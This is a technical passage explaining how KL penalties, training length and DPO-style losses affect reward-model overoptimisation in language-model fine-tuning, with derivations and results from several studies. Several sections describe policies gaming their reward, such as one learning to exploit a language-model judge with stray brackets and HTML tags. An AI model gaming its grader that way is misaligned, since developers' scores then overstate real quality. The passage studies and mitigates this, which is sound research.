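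At a given KL distance, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would wrongly conclude that the penalty had produced a better policy at the same distance. Because the penalty always widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

The researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, and say they had seen some evidence of this. The sweep also covers only one pair of models. Even with beta at zero, PPO slows the drift from the reference policy, because it discourages large moves away from a recent copy of the policy being trained. The researchers do not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

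### An idealised model of training

The shared curve is what one would expect if training followed a simple rule. The model below is an idealisation. It assumes that each update is exact, that it reaches every possible response, and that the network can represent any distribution. At each step, the update multiplies the probability of every response by the exponential of a step size $\eta$ times its penalised reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

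$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\eta\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]\right).$$

Suppose that after $t$ steps the policy is the reference reweighted by $\exp(c_t\,r(y))$ for some number $c_t$. This is true at the start, with $c_0 = 0$. The log-ratio is then $c_t\,r(y)$ minus a constant that is the same for every response, and the rescaling removes the constant. Substituting gives

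$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\left[(1-\eta\beta)\,c_t + \eta\right] r(y)\big).$$

The policy keeps the same form, and only $c$ changes. Solving the recurrence from $c_0 = 0$ gives

$$c_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 - (1-\eta\beta)^t\Big), \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_t = \eta t \ \text{ when } \beta = 0.$$

Beta and the number of steps affect the policy only through $c$. Two runs with the same $c$ have identical policies, so they also have the same KL distance, proxy reward and gold reward. The optimal policy for a given beta has this form too, with $c = 1/\beta$, so an unpenalised run that stops after $t$ steps reaches the exact optimum for a beta of $1/(\eta t)$. Gao and colleagues rely on a similar equivalence when they apply Korbak's Bayesian reading of penalised runs to their own unpenalised runs.

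Turning $c$ into a KL distance requires an assumption about the rewards. Suppose they are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{cr}$ raises its mean by $c\sigma^2$ and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL distance is the average of $cr$ under the new policy minus the logarithm of the normalising constant:

$$\mathrm{KL} = c\,(m + c\sigma^2) - \left(cm + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2.$$

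### Steps set the distance early and beta sets it late

The table shows a worked example with a step size of 0.01 and a reward variance of 1. The last column gives the number of steps an unpenalised run takes to reach exactly the same policy as the penalised one.

| Steps | c, no penalty | c, beta = 0.1 | KL distance, no penalty (nats) | KL distance, beta = 0.1 (nats) | Unpenalised steps to the same policy |
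|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 95 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 259 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 50 | 20 | 632 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 9.5 | 450 | 45 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

After 100 steps, the penalty has made almost no difference. After 3,000 steps, $c$ is 30 in the unpenalised run and 9.5 in the penalised run, close to the latter's ceiling of $1/\beta = 10$. The penalty starts to make a substantial difference at around $1/(\eta\beta)$ steps, which is 1,000 here.

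Well before that point, the KL distance is about $\eta^2t^2\sigma^2/2$, which does not depend on beta. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the distance, while doubling beta to 0.2 lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41 nats at step 100. Well after that point, the distance approaches $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, which does not depend on the number of steps. At step 3,000, doubling beta cuts the distance from 45 nats to 12, while training for twice as long adds only 5 nats.

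Gao and colleagues found that the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, and levelled off with larger penalties. Because of the quadratic growth, they assumed in their formula for repeated rounds of tuning that the square roots of the distances add up.

A published value of beta is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy moved, unless the run was long enough for the penalty to limit that movement. The step size in the model has no exact equivalent in a real optimiser's settings, so a developer can't calculate $1/(\eta\beta)$ from a configuration file. The KL curve is a better guide. If it is still rising steeply when the run ends, the number of steps probably affected the final distance more than beta did.

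In the idealised model, stopping early takes fewer training steps than using a penalty. The penalised run needs 3,000 steps to reach a policy that the unpenalised run passes at step 950. However, the penalty makes the timing of the stop less important. If the unpenalised run continued for twice as long as intended, its distance would rise from 45 nats to 180. If gold reward peaked at 45 nats, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning implies that this would lose about 39% of the peak reward. The penalised run could continue to step 6,000 and reach only 50 nats.

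The assumption that rewards are normally distributed fails in long runs, because real rewards have a maximum. Verifiable rewards are an extreme case. Suppose a response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time. Reweighting by reward can then raise the KL distance to at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, where every response is correct. A beta of 0.1 gives an optimum within 0.01 nats of that limit, so here the idealised run ends in nearly the same place with or without the penalty. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course shows the KL curve of an unpenalised GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a verifiable reward. Over about a million episodes, the KL distance rose and then fluctuated instead of continuing to grow with the square of the number of steps.

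### Why real runs leave the idealised path

In the idealised model, two policies at the same KL distance have the same proxy reward, so the model does not explain why the penalised policies had higher proxy reward. The reweighted policy is the optimum for a beta of $1/c$, so no other policy at its KL distance has a higher average proxy reward. A real run falls short of this optimum because updates based on a limited number of samples also change the policy in ways unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes add KL distance without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A penalty would tend to reverse these changes, because they increase the penalty without raising the reward, while stopping early leaves them in place. This is probably why the penalty improved proxy reward at a given distance, but it does not explain why gold reward did not also improve.

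Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a real run can fall short of the optimum. They tuned a model with 124 million parameters to continue stories in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Since they knew the reward function, they could estimate the best possible reward at each KL distance by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After 2 million episodes, PPO's reward was well below the optimum for its KL distance. Further training closed most of the gap, so more steps raised the reward the policy earned at a given distance. The classifier was the true reward in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether longer training would bring the same gain with a faulty reward model.

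Another difference is that the idealised update changes the probability of every response, whereas a real algorithm learns only from responses it has sampled. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small language models that play text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but if the key fails twice, it is better to try another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the models saw this switch in earlier training.

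The runs used GRPO, in which the model can learn the switch from a group of attempts at the same puzzle only if at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. About half of the runs learned to switch when the starting model's probabilities implied 35 such groups over the whole run. When the switch was very rare at the start, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that shorter runs had failed to learn. The short runs had moved away from the better action, so they were not simply earlier stages of the successful long runs.

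These experiments had no KL penalty by default, but the researchers repeated many of them with a strong one. Runs with the penalty needed about 1.5 times as many successful groups. More training could therefore make up for the penalty, at least in this setting, roughly as the idealised model predicts before beta's ceiling takes effect. The factor of 1.5 should not be applied to large models, because the puzzles use an artificial language of 108 tokens, the largest model has 85 million parameters, and the researchers describe their threshold as specific to this setting.

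### Equal betas can lead to unequal distances

In the idealised model, beta, the step size and the number of steps fix the KL distance exactly, but real runs also vary randomly. Near the threshold in the puzzle experiments, one run could learn the switch for all nine test rules while another with identical settings learned it for none. Ziegler and colleagues had a related problem with PPO, where KL distance varied between seeds at the same beta and made runs hard to compare.

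For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let the program adjust beta to reach it. Let $D_t$ be the KL distance measured at update $t$ and $D_{\text{target}}$ the target. The program computes the relative error, limited to 20% in either direction, and changes beta by a tenth of it:

$$e_t = \min\!\left(0.2,\ \max\!\left(-0.2,\ \frac{D_t}{D_{\text{target}}} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{10}\,e_t\right)\beta_t.$$

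If the measured distance is 10% above the target, $e_t$ is 0.1 and beta rises by 1%. If the distance is below the target, beta falls. Beta stops changing only when the two are equal. Because $e_t$ is limited, each update changes beta by at most 2%, so doubling beta takes at least 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, but kept beta fixed for summaries. Lambert traces the idea of adjusting beta to the original PPO paper, which includes a version that doubles or halves the penalty coefficient to keep the distance near a target.

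The controller adjusts beta to keep the KL distance near a chosen target. If gold reward depends only on distance, as in the sweep by Gao and colleagues, distance is the right quantity to set. But the controller adjusts beta slowly, which can cause problems. If a run stays well below the target for its first 100 updates, the controller would cut beta to about an eighth of its starting value, and the distance might then overshoot the target before the controller could raise beta again.

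Rescaling the reward changes the effect of a given beta, but Gao and colleagues expect it to have little or no effect on a run without a KL penalty, because the Adam optimiser they used adjusts for the size of the gradients. A step count from such a run may therefore transfer more easily than a value of beta to a reward model with a different scale.

### Does a penalty help when the run can also stop early?

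If a penalty were only a form of early stopping, it would add nothing to an unpenalised run stopped at its best point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, using reward models trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. They stopped every run early based on its win rate in training, then had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the final policies' answers with a fixed set of reference answers.

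| Model size | Win rate before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty improved results by 4 to 9 percentage points even though all the runs could stop early. This suggests, but does not prove, that a larger beta is not simply equivalent to fewer training steps. The researchers searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, so the penalised runs had more chances to do well. An unpenalised run also moves faster and may pass its best point between two evaluations. The comparison also does not match the runs by KL distance, so it does not directly contradict the shared curve.

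In the idealised model, periodically replacing the reference with the current policy leads to the same optimum as a smaller beta. In the same paper's summarisation runs with a gold reward model, however, no fixed beta matched the gold scores that these resets achieved.

Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When the reward came from a program that checked the answers and their format, the penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's test accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the reward came from a small language model that judged the answers, the larger model's accuracy ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one.

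These results do not test the equivalence, because nothing indicates that the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint. In the runs they plot for the smaller model with the language-model judge, accuracy without the KL penalty peaked early, before the policy learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and HTML tags. Stopping at the peak would have avoided some of the later drop in accuracy. With the more reliable program-based checks, the smaller model could still improve a lot by moving further from its starting point, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping too soon.

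### Raising beta after quality has peaked

Huang and colleagues tested whether a penalty could stop a decline that had already begun in a mathematics model. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) peaked at about 37% at step 140 and had dropped by step 200, although the reward on the training problems kept rising. The reward came from checking answers, so a faulty reward model could not have caused the decline. They think the policy had settled on ways of solving the training problems that did not carry over to new ones.

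They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, which also became the reference policy, and tried four values of beta. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, accuracy improved briefly and then fell. At 1.0, accuracy stayed stable but did not improve, and the KL distance was close to zero.

The accuracy results mostly fit the idea that beta and training steps are interchangeable. The three smaller penalties delayed the decline, as expected if they slowed the policy's movement without changing its direction. The largest penalty kept the policy near the starting checkpoint, so the researchers could have got much the same model by stopping at step 140. The brief improvement at the smaller values might be a real advantage of the penalty, but it is hard to be sure because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the researchers had used the same problems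 to choose the starting checkpoint. They also plot accuracy against steps rather than KL distance, so we can't tell whether the penalised and unpenalised runs declined at the same distance.

The KL results fit less well. In the idealised model with normal rewards, forward and reverse KL are both $c^2\sigma^2/2$, so a larger beta should reduce them equally. In these runs it reduced forward KL much less than reverse KL, which suggests that the penalised policies were still dropping kinds of answer that the reference policy would give. If so, a long penalised run and a short unpenalised one could end at the same KL distance with different policies. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy with the k2 estimator, which gives the correct gradient for reverse KL, so the choice of estimator does not explain the decline. They also tried penalising distance from the original base model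 instead of the best checkpoint, and performance deteriorated rapidly.

Lambert reports a similar trade-off in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapse less severely but lowered the reward, and his team set beta to zero in the final version.

A penalty may also have effects that last after it is removed. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, compares two runs of a Gemma 4 model, one with no penalty and one with a beta of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. The unpenalised policy soon lost most of the variety in its outputs and its accuracy levelled off, while the penalised one stayed more varied and kept improving well beyond that point. In the idealised model, such a small and brief penalty would only have put the second run very slightly behind the first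 on the same path. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance, but stopping the unpenalised run earlier would not have produced the other run's later gains.

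## Do DPO and other offline methods follow the same pattern?

In the experiments described so far, the policy wrote responses during training and a reward model or a program scored them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps and trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, which makes it an offline method. Its loss comes from the same penalised objective and contains the same beta, but it does not measure the policy's KL distance during training. Quality still rises and then falls as that distance grows, often within the first quarter of one pass through the data.

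### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the optimal policy, which reweights the reference by the exponential of reward over beta. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

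The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is too expensive to compute. But the standard model of labellers' choices, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))})$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels, and the difference in reward is beta times the log-ratio gap

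$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. DPO makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons. The policy now acts as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update has a weight of $1/(1+e^{\beta h})$, which approaches zero once the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

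In reinforcement learning, beta multiplies a distance measured on the policy's own samples, whereas in DPO it multiplies a gap between two responses already in the dataset. The policy generates no text during DPO training, so the loss does not penalise it for what it would now write.

### How far a comparison moves the policy

If labellers prefer one response to another a fraction $p$ of the time, the loss for that pair is lowest when $\beta h = \log(p/(1-p))$, where $h$ is the increase in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. For a 90% preference, $h$ has to reach $2.197/\beta$, which is 22 nats with beta at 0.1 and 220 nats with beta at 0.01. Even at the larger beta, the odds have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

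The gap differs from the KL distance. Suppose a prompt has only these two responses and the reference gives each half the time. A policy that fits the 90% preference nearly always gives the preferred response, so its KL distance is almost exactly log 2, or 0.69 nats, whether beta is 0.1 or 0.01. Its forward KL is about 10 nats when beta is 0.1 and 109 when beta is 0.01, because the rejected response has become so unlikely.

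A pair with only one label has a recorded preference of 100%, and then the gap that minimises the loss is infinite. How far the policy gets depends on both beta and the number of steps. As a simplification, treat $h$ as the only parameter and apply plain gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$. After $t$ steps,

$$\beta h + e^{\beta h} = 1 + \eta\beta^2 t.$$

Early in training, $h$ is about $\eta\beta t/2$, so a larger beta moves the policy faster, though optimisers that rescale gradients remove much of this effect. Late in training, $h$ is about $\log(\eta\beta^2 t)/\beta$. It keeps growing, but more and more slowly, whereas the penalty in the idealised model of reinforcement learning gave the policy a ceiling of $1/\beta$.

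*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a systematic sweep of beta in DPO, similarly treats a larger beta as stronger pressure from the preferences, contrary to convention. It also reports that two training paths ending at the same beta gave measurably different results on the same tests, so the final beta did not determine the model.

### IPO's fixed margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that near-certain preferences remove the KL constraint. If one response always wins, the optimal policy gives the other a probability of zero, however large beta is. Small samples often make a preference look certain. If the true preference is 80%, three comparisons will all go the same way about half the time. They argued that reinforcement learning is less affected because developers regularise the reward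 model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed distribution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimum as the reference reweighted by the exponential of that probability over beta. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, no response's weight can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, and the KL distance of the optimum is at most $1/\beta$. The loss for training on recorded comparisons is

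$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

IPO's target gap is 5 nats with beta at 0.1 and 50 nats with beta at 0.01. At either beta, DPO would reach about the same gap for a 62% preference. Overshooting the target raises IPO's loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO learned to always give the top response at every beta they tried, while IPO kept the policy close to the reference when beta was large.

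IPO still constrains only the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss keeps each response's probability near its value under the reference policy. Both responses in a pair could become a thousand times less likely without changing the loss.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can fit a modest target perfectly and still make the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, if the reference favoured the rejected response strongly enough. With IPO and beta at 0.1, this happens when the reference makes the rejected response more than about 150 times as likely as the chosen one, a ratio that long responses can easily reach.

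### Win rate against KL distance

The main measurements come from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of beta. SLiC's loss for a pair falls to zero once $\beta h$ reaches 1. The win rate is the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. They evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run as well as the final model.

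With all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Most of the runs with small betas, which allow a larger KL distance, had their highest win rate within the first 25% of the epoch (one pass through the data). Their KL distance then kept rising while their win rate fell. An epoch was about 720 updates, and the learning rate took the first 150 to reach its full value, so these runs peaked soon after that. Because there were so few checkpoints, the exact timing of each peak is uncertain.

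IPO reached a lower KL distance than the other losses at the same beta and was less prone to overoptimisation, with little or no decline for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. In Gao and colleagues' results, by contrast, the two policy sizes peaked at almost the same distance. The difference may arise because the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network in DPO, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

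The researchers then fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in the square root of KL distance, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a hump when win rate is plotted against the square root of KL distance, but don't show which formula describes it. The test also measured only how well each curve fitted existing points.

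One set of fits combined final models with intermediate checkpoints, so the same curve was fitted to policies that reached a given KL distance with a small beta and policies that reached it through more training steps. This is roughly what one would expect if beta and training steps were interchangeable, but the researchers did not test whether the two kinds of policy differ at equal distance. A win rate based on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could hide a moderate difference.

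They reported the same general pattern for DPO and SLiC, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common in such methods.

### What a developer can monitor

Training loss is a poor substitute for KL distance. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between a checkpoint's loss and its win rate. Implicit reward accuracy, which is how often the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, was no more useful. It had a weak positive relationship with win rate under IPO, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could therefore miss the one with the highest win rate.

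Forward KL can take less compute to monitor because it needs no new samples. Developers usually train the reference on the chosen responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble its output. The average of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ over held-out chosen responses then approximates forward KL. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this estimate and found the same rise and fall. Win rate therefore improved with some drop in the probability of chosen responses and declined only when the drop was larger.

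Length explains part of the problem. A version of DPO that corrects for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL distance but did not remove the decline. The researchers also measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward. The relationship was stronger in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, a small KL distance does not by itself prevent a policy from learning a crude preference for long answers.

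### Why unseen responses can gain probability

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to having few comparisons relative to the number of possible responses. Each comparison constrains the gap between two responses, and 92,000 comparisons leave nearly all other responses unconstrained.

Their simplest example has three responses and two comparisons. The first response beats the second in one comparison and loses to it in the other, and the third never appears. If the reference gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy splits all its probability between them, and another gives nearly all of it to the third response. If the reference gives the third response 1% of the time, these two policies have the same loss but KL distances of 0.01 and 4.6 nats. Measuring KL distance on the policy's own samples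 would reveal the difference.

IPO has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that its loss has infinitely many minima when a response is missing from the comparisons. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum requires the comparisons to cover every response the policy can give.

Rafailov and colleagues showed in a small experiment that training can move probability to responses outside the data. They trained a recurrent network to choose a path through a branching tree, first on three example paths and then on one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, at each of three values of beta. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings moved probability to different paths.

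*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes how, as a result, an update to a language model can improve the ranking of the pairs in the data while making bad responses outside the data more likely. The DPO loss then falls, although neither the win rate nor the distance from the reference has improved.

DPO does restrain the policy while it is still close to the reference. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show this by expanding the loss around $h = 0$. For DPO the expansion is

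$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[h] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

The term in $h$ widens the gap and the term in $h^2$ limits it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term would be proportional to the gradient of the KL distance. In offline training the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so this holds only near the start of training. In an example with four responses, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at large values of beta but diverged quickly at small ones. At some settings they pointed in opposing directions, so the squared term would have increased the policy's KL distance instead of limiting it.

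Nguyen and colleagues propose weighting each preference pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the reference to produce its two responses, so pairs that the policy has almost stopped producing have little influence on training. They cap the weights to prevent extreme values, and they report that the method reduces overoptimisation, especially when beta is small.

### Coverage of the data

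*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) derives the conditions that comparison data must meet for offline training to succeed. It assumes the compared responses come from the reference policy. DPO and IPO then need "global coverage", which means that under every policy being considered, the probability of any response is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference.

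Their proof for DPO uses three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only two of them. If the implicit reward is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both of these, each gets only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the rest. With $\delta = 0.01$, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability when beta is 0.1 and 63% when beta is 0.01. The KL distance is infinite because the reference never produces this response. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the distance would be finite but could still be large. If the reference gave the third response a probability of $e^{-100}$, then putting 9.5% on that response would add about 9 nats to the KL distance.

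In reinforcement learning, a limit on the reward also limits the distance. The reference has no penalty, so the optimal policy must gain at least as much reward as it loses to the penalty. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and beta at 0.1, this bound is 20 nats. DPO has no such bound because its implicit reward has no limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as a reason for preferring IPO. But Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, IPO's loss also permits policies at an infinite KL distance from the reference, even though its intended optimum is within a KL distance of $1/\beta$.

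Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO. HyPO samples responses from the policy during training only to estimate this penalty, so they need no labels. The researchers tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, training for one epoch with three random seeds.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
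| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO at a much smaller KL distance for both models. These comparisons are between whole runs, so they don't show whether a DPO run stopped at 27 nats would have done as well as HyPO. In a separate five-epoch test, HyPO drifted less from the reference than DPO did.

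The benefit was less consistent for a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% before tuning, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

A drop in the probability of both responses in a pair isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is missing from the data, but the model generalises from the responses it has seen and makes the best one more likely. How the network generalises determines whether probability moves to better or worse responses, and KL distance doesn't distinguish between the two.

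Developers often reuse public datasets, so the responses being compared often don't come from the reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's optimum in which the reference and the source of the compared responses play separate roles. When the two differ, a policy can be close to the reference and still produce responses unlike any that labellers judged. The original DPO paper recommends first training the reference on the chosen responses, which reduces this mismatch.

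### The choice of beta and reference in DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how sensitive DPO is to beta. They tuned two 7-billion-parameter models for up to three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2. The last column of the table gives the share of held-out pairs for which the Mistral policy made the better response more likely.

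| Beta | Mistral-7B score | Tulu-2-7B score | Pairs ranked correctly by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 70.4% |

Both models did best at a beta well below 0.1, the value in the published recipes that the researchers followed. Tulu scored highest at 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01, and was degenerate at 0.005. Mistral's ranking of pairs kept improving at 0.005, although its answers got worse. The researchers chose checkpoints by validation loss, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to quality, so better checkpoints might have changed which beta did best.

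Liu and colleagues also compared token probabilities before and after tuning. At smaller betas, a few tokens became far less likely, some by a factor of around 22,000 on average. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, and answers grew longer. With beta at 0.01, Mistral's average answer grew from 205 tokens before tuning to 359 after. A constraint on the whole response did not prevent these large changes to single tokens.

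They then replaced the reference with a stronger model while still starting from the original policy. With a later Mistral model as the reference, Mistral-7B reached 20.25, close to the reference's own score of 20.55. Mistral-7B reached only 15.37 with Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference, although that model scored 34.40. Tulu did better with the Llama reference than with itself as the reference, but with the Mistral reference it never got back to its original score. They suggest that the reference has to resemble the policy, since each model did best with a reference from its own family.

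The best beta was 1.0 for both successful pairings, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the policy was its own reference. At 1.0, a 90% preference needs a gap of only 2.2 nats, so the policy probably improved mostly by adopting the stronger model's ranking of responses. The best beta can therefore differ by a factor of 50 or more between references.

The quality reached at a given KL distance also depends on the training method. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO with a variant that adapts the strength of the KL penalty and with methods that update the reference during training. It uses four betas from 0.01 to 0.5 on Anthropic's comparison data. The adaptive variant had a higher best score than DPO and a better trade-off between KL distance and performance than the methods that update the reference.

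## What does a small KL distance guarantee, and what can it hide?

The curves of quality against KL distance come from particular reward models and runs. A guarantee must hold for every policy at a given distance, whatever the reward model got wrong. Such guarantees exist, but they bound only averages, and most become useless within the first few nats. A policy can stay well within those bounds and still often produce a response that the reference policy almost never gave.

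### What the distance limits

Take any score $f$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far tuning can move its average:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

For a score with a range of width 1, the average can move by at most 0.1 at 0.02 nats and by at most 0.5 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 6 to 10 nats, and the DPO policies that Song and colleagues measured were at 45 and 69. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a limit of $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 at every finite distance but is already 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.99998 at 10. For a score with a range of width $R$, these limits are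 $R$ times as large.

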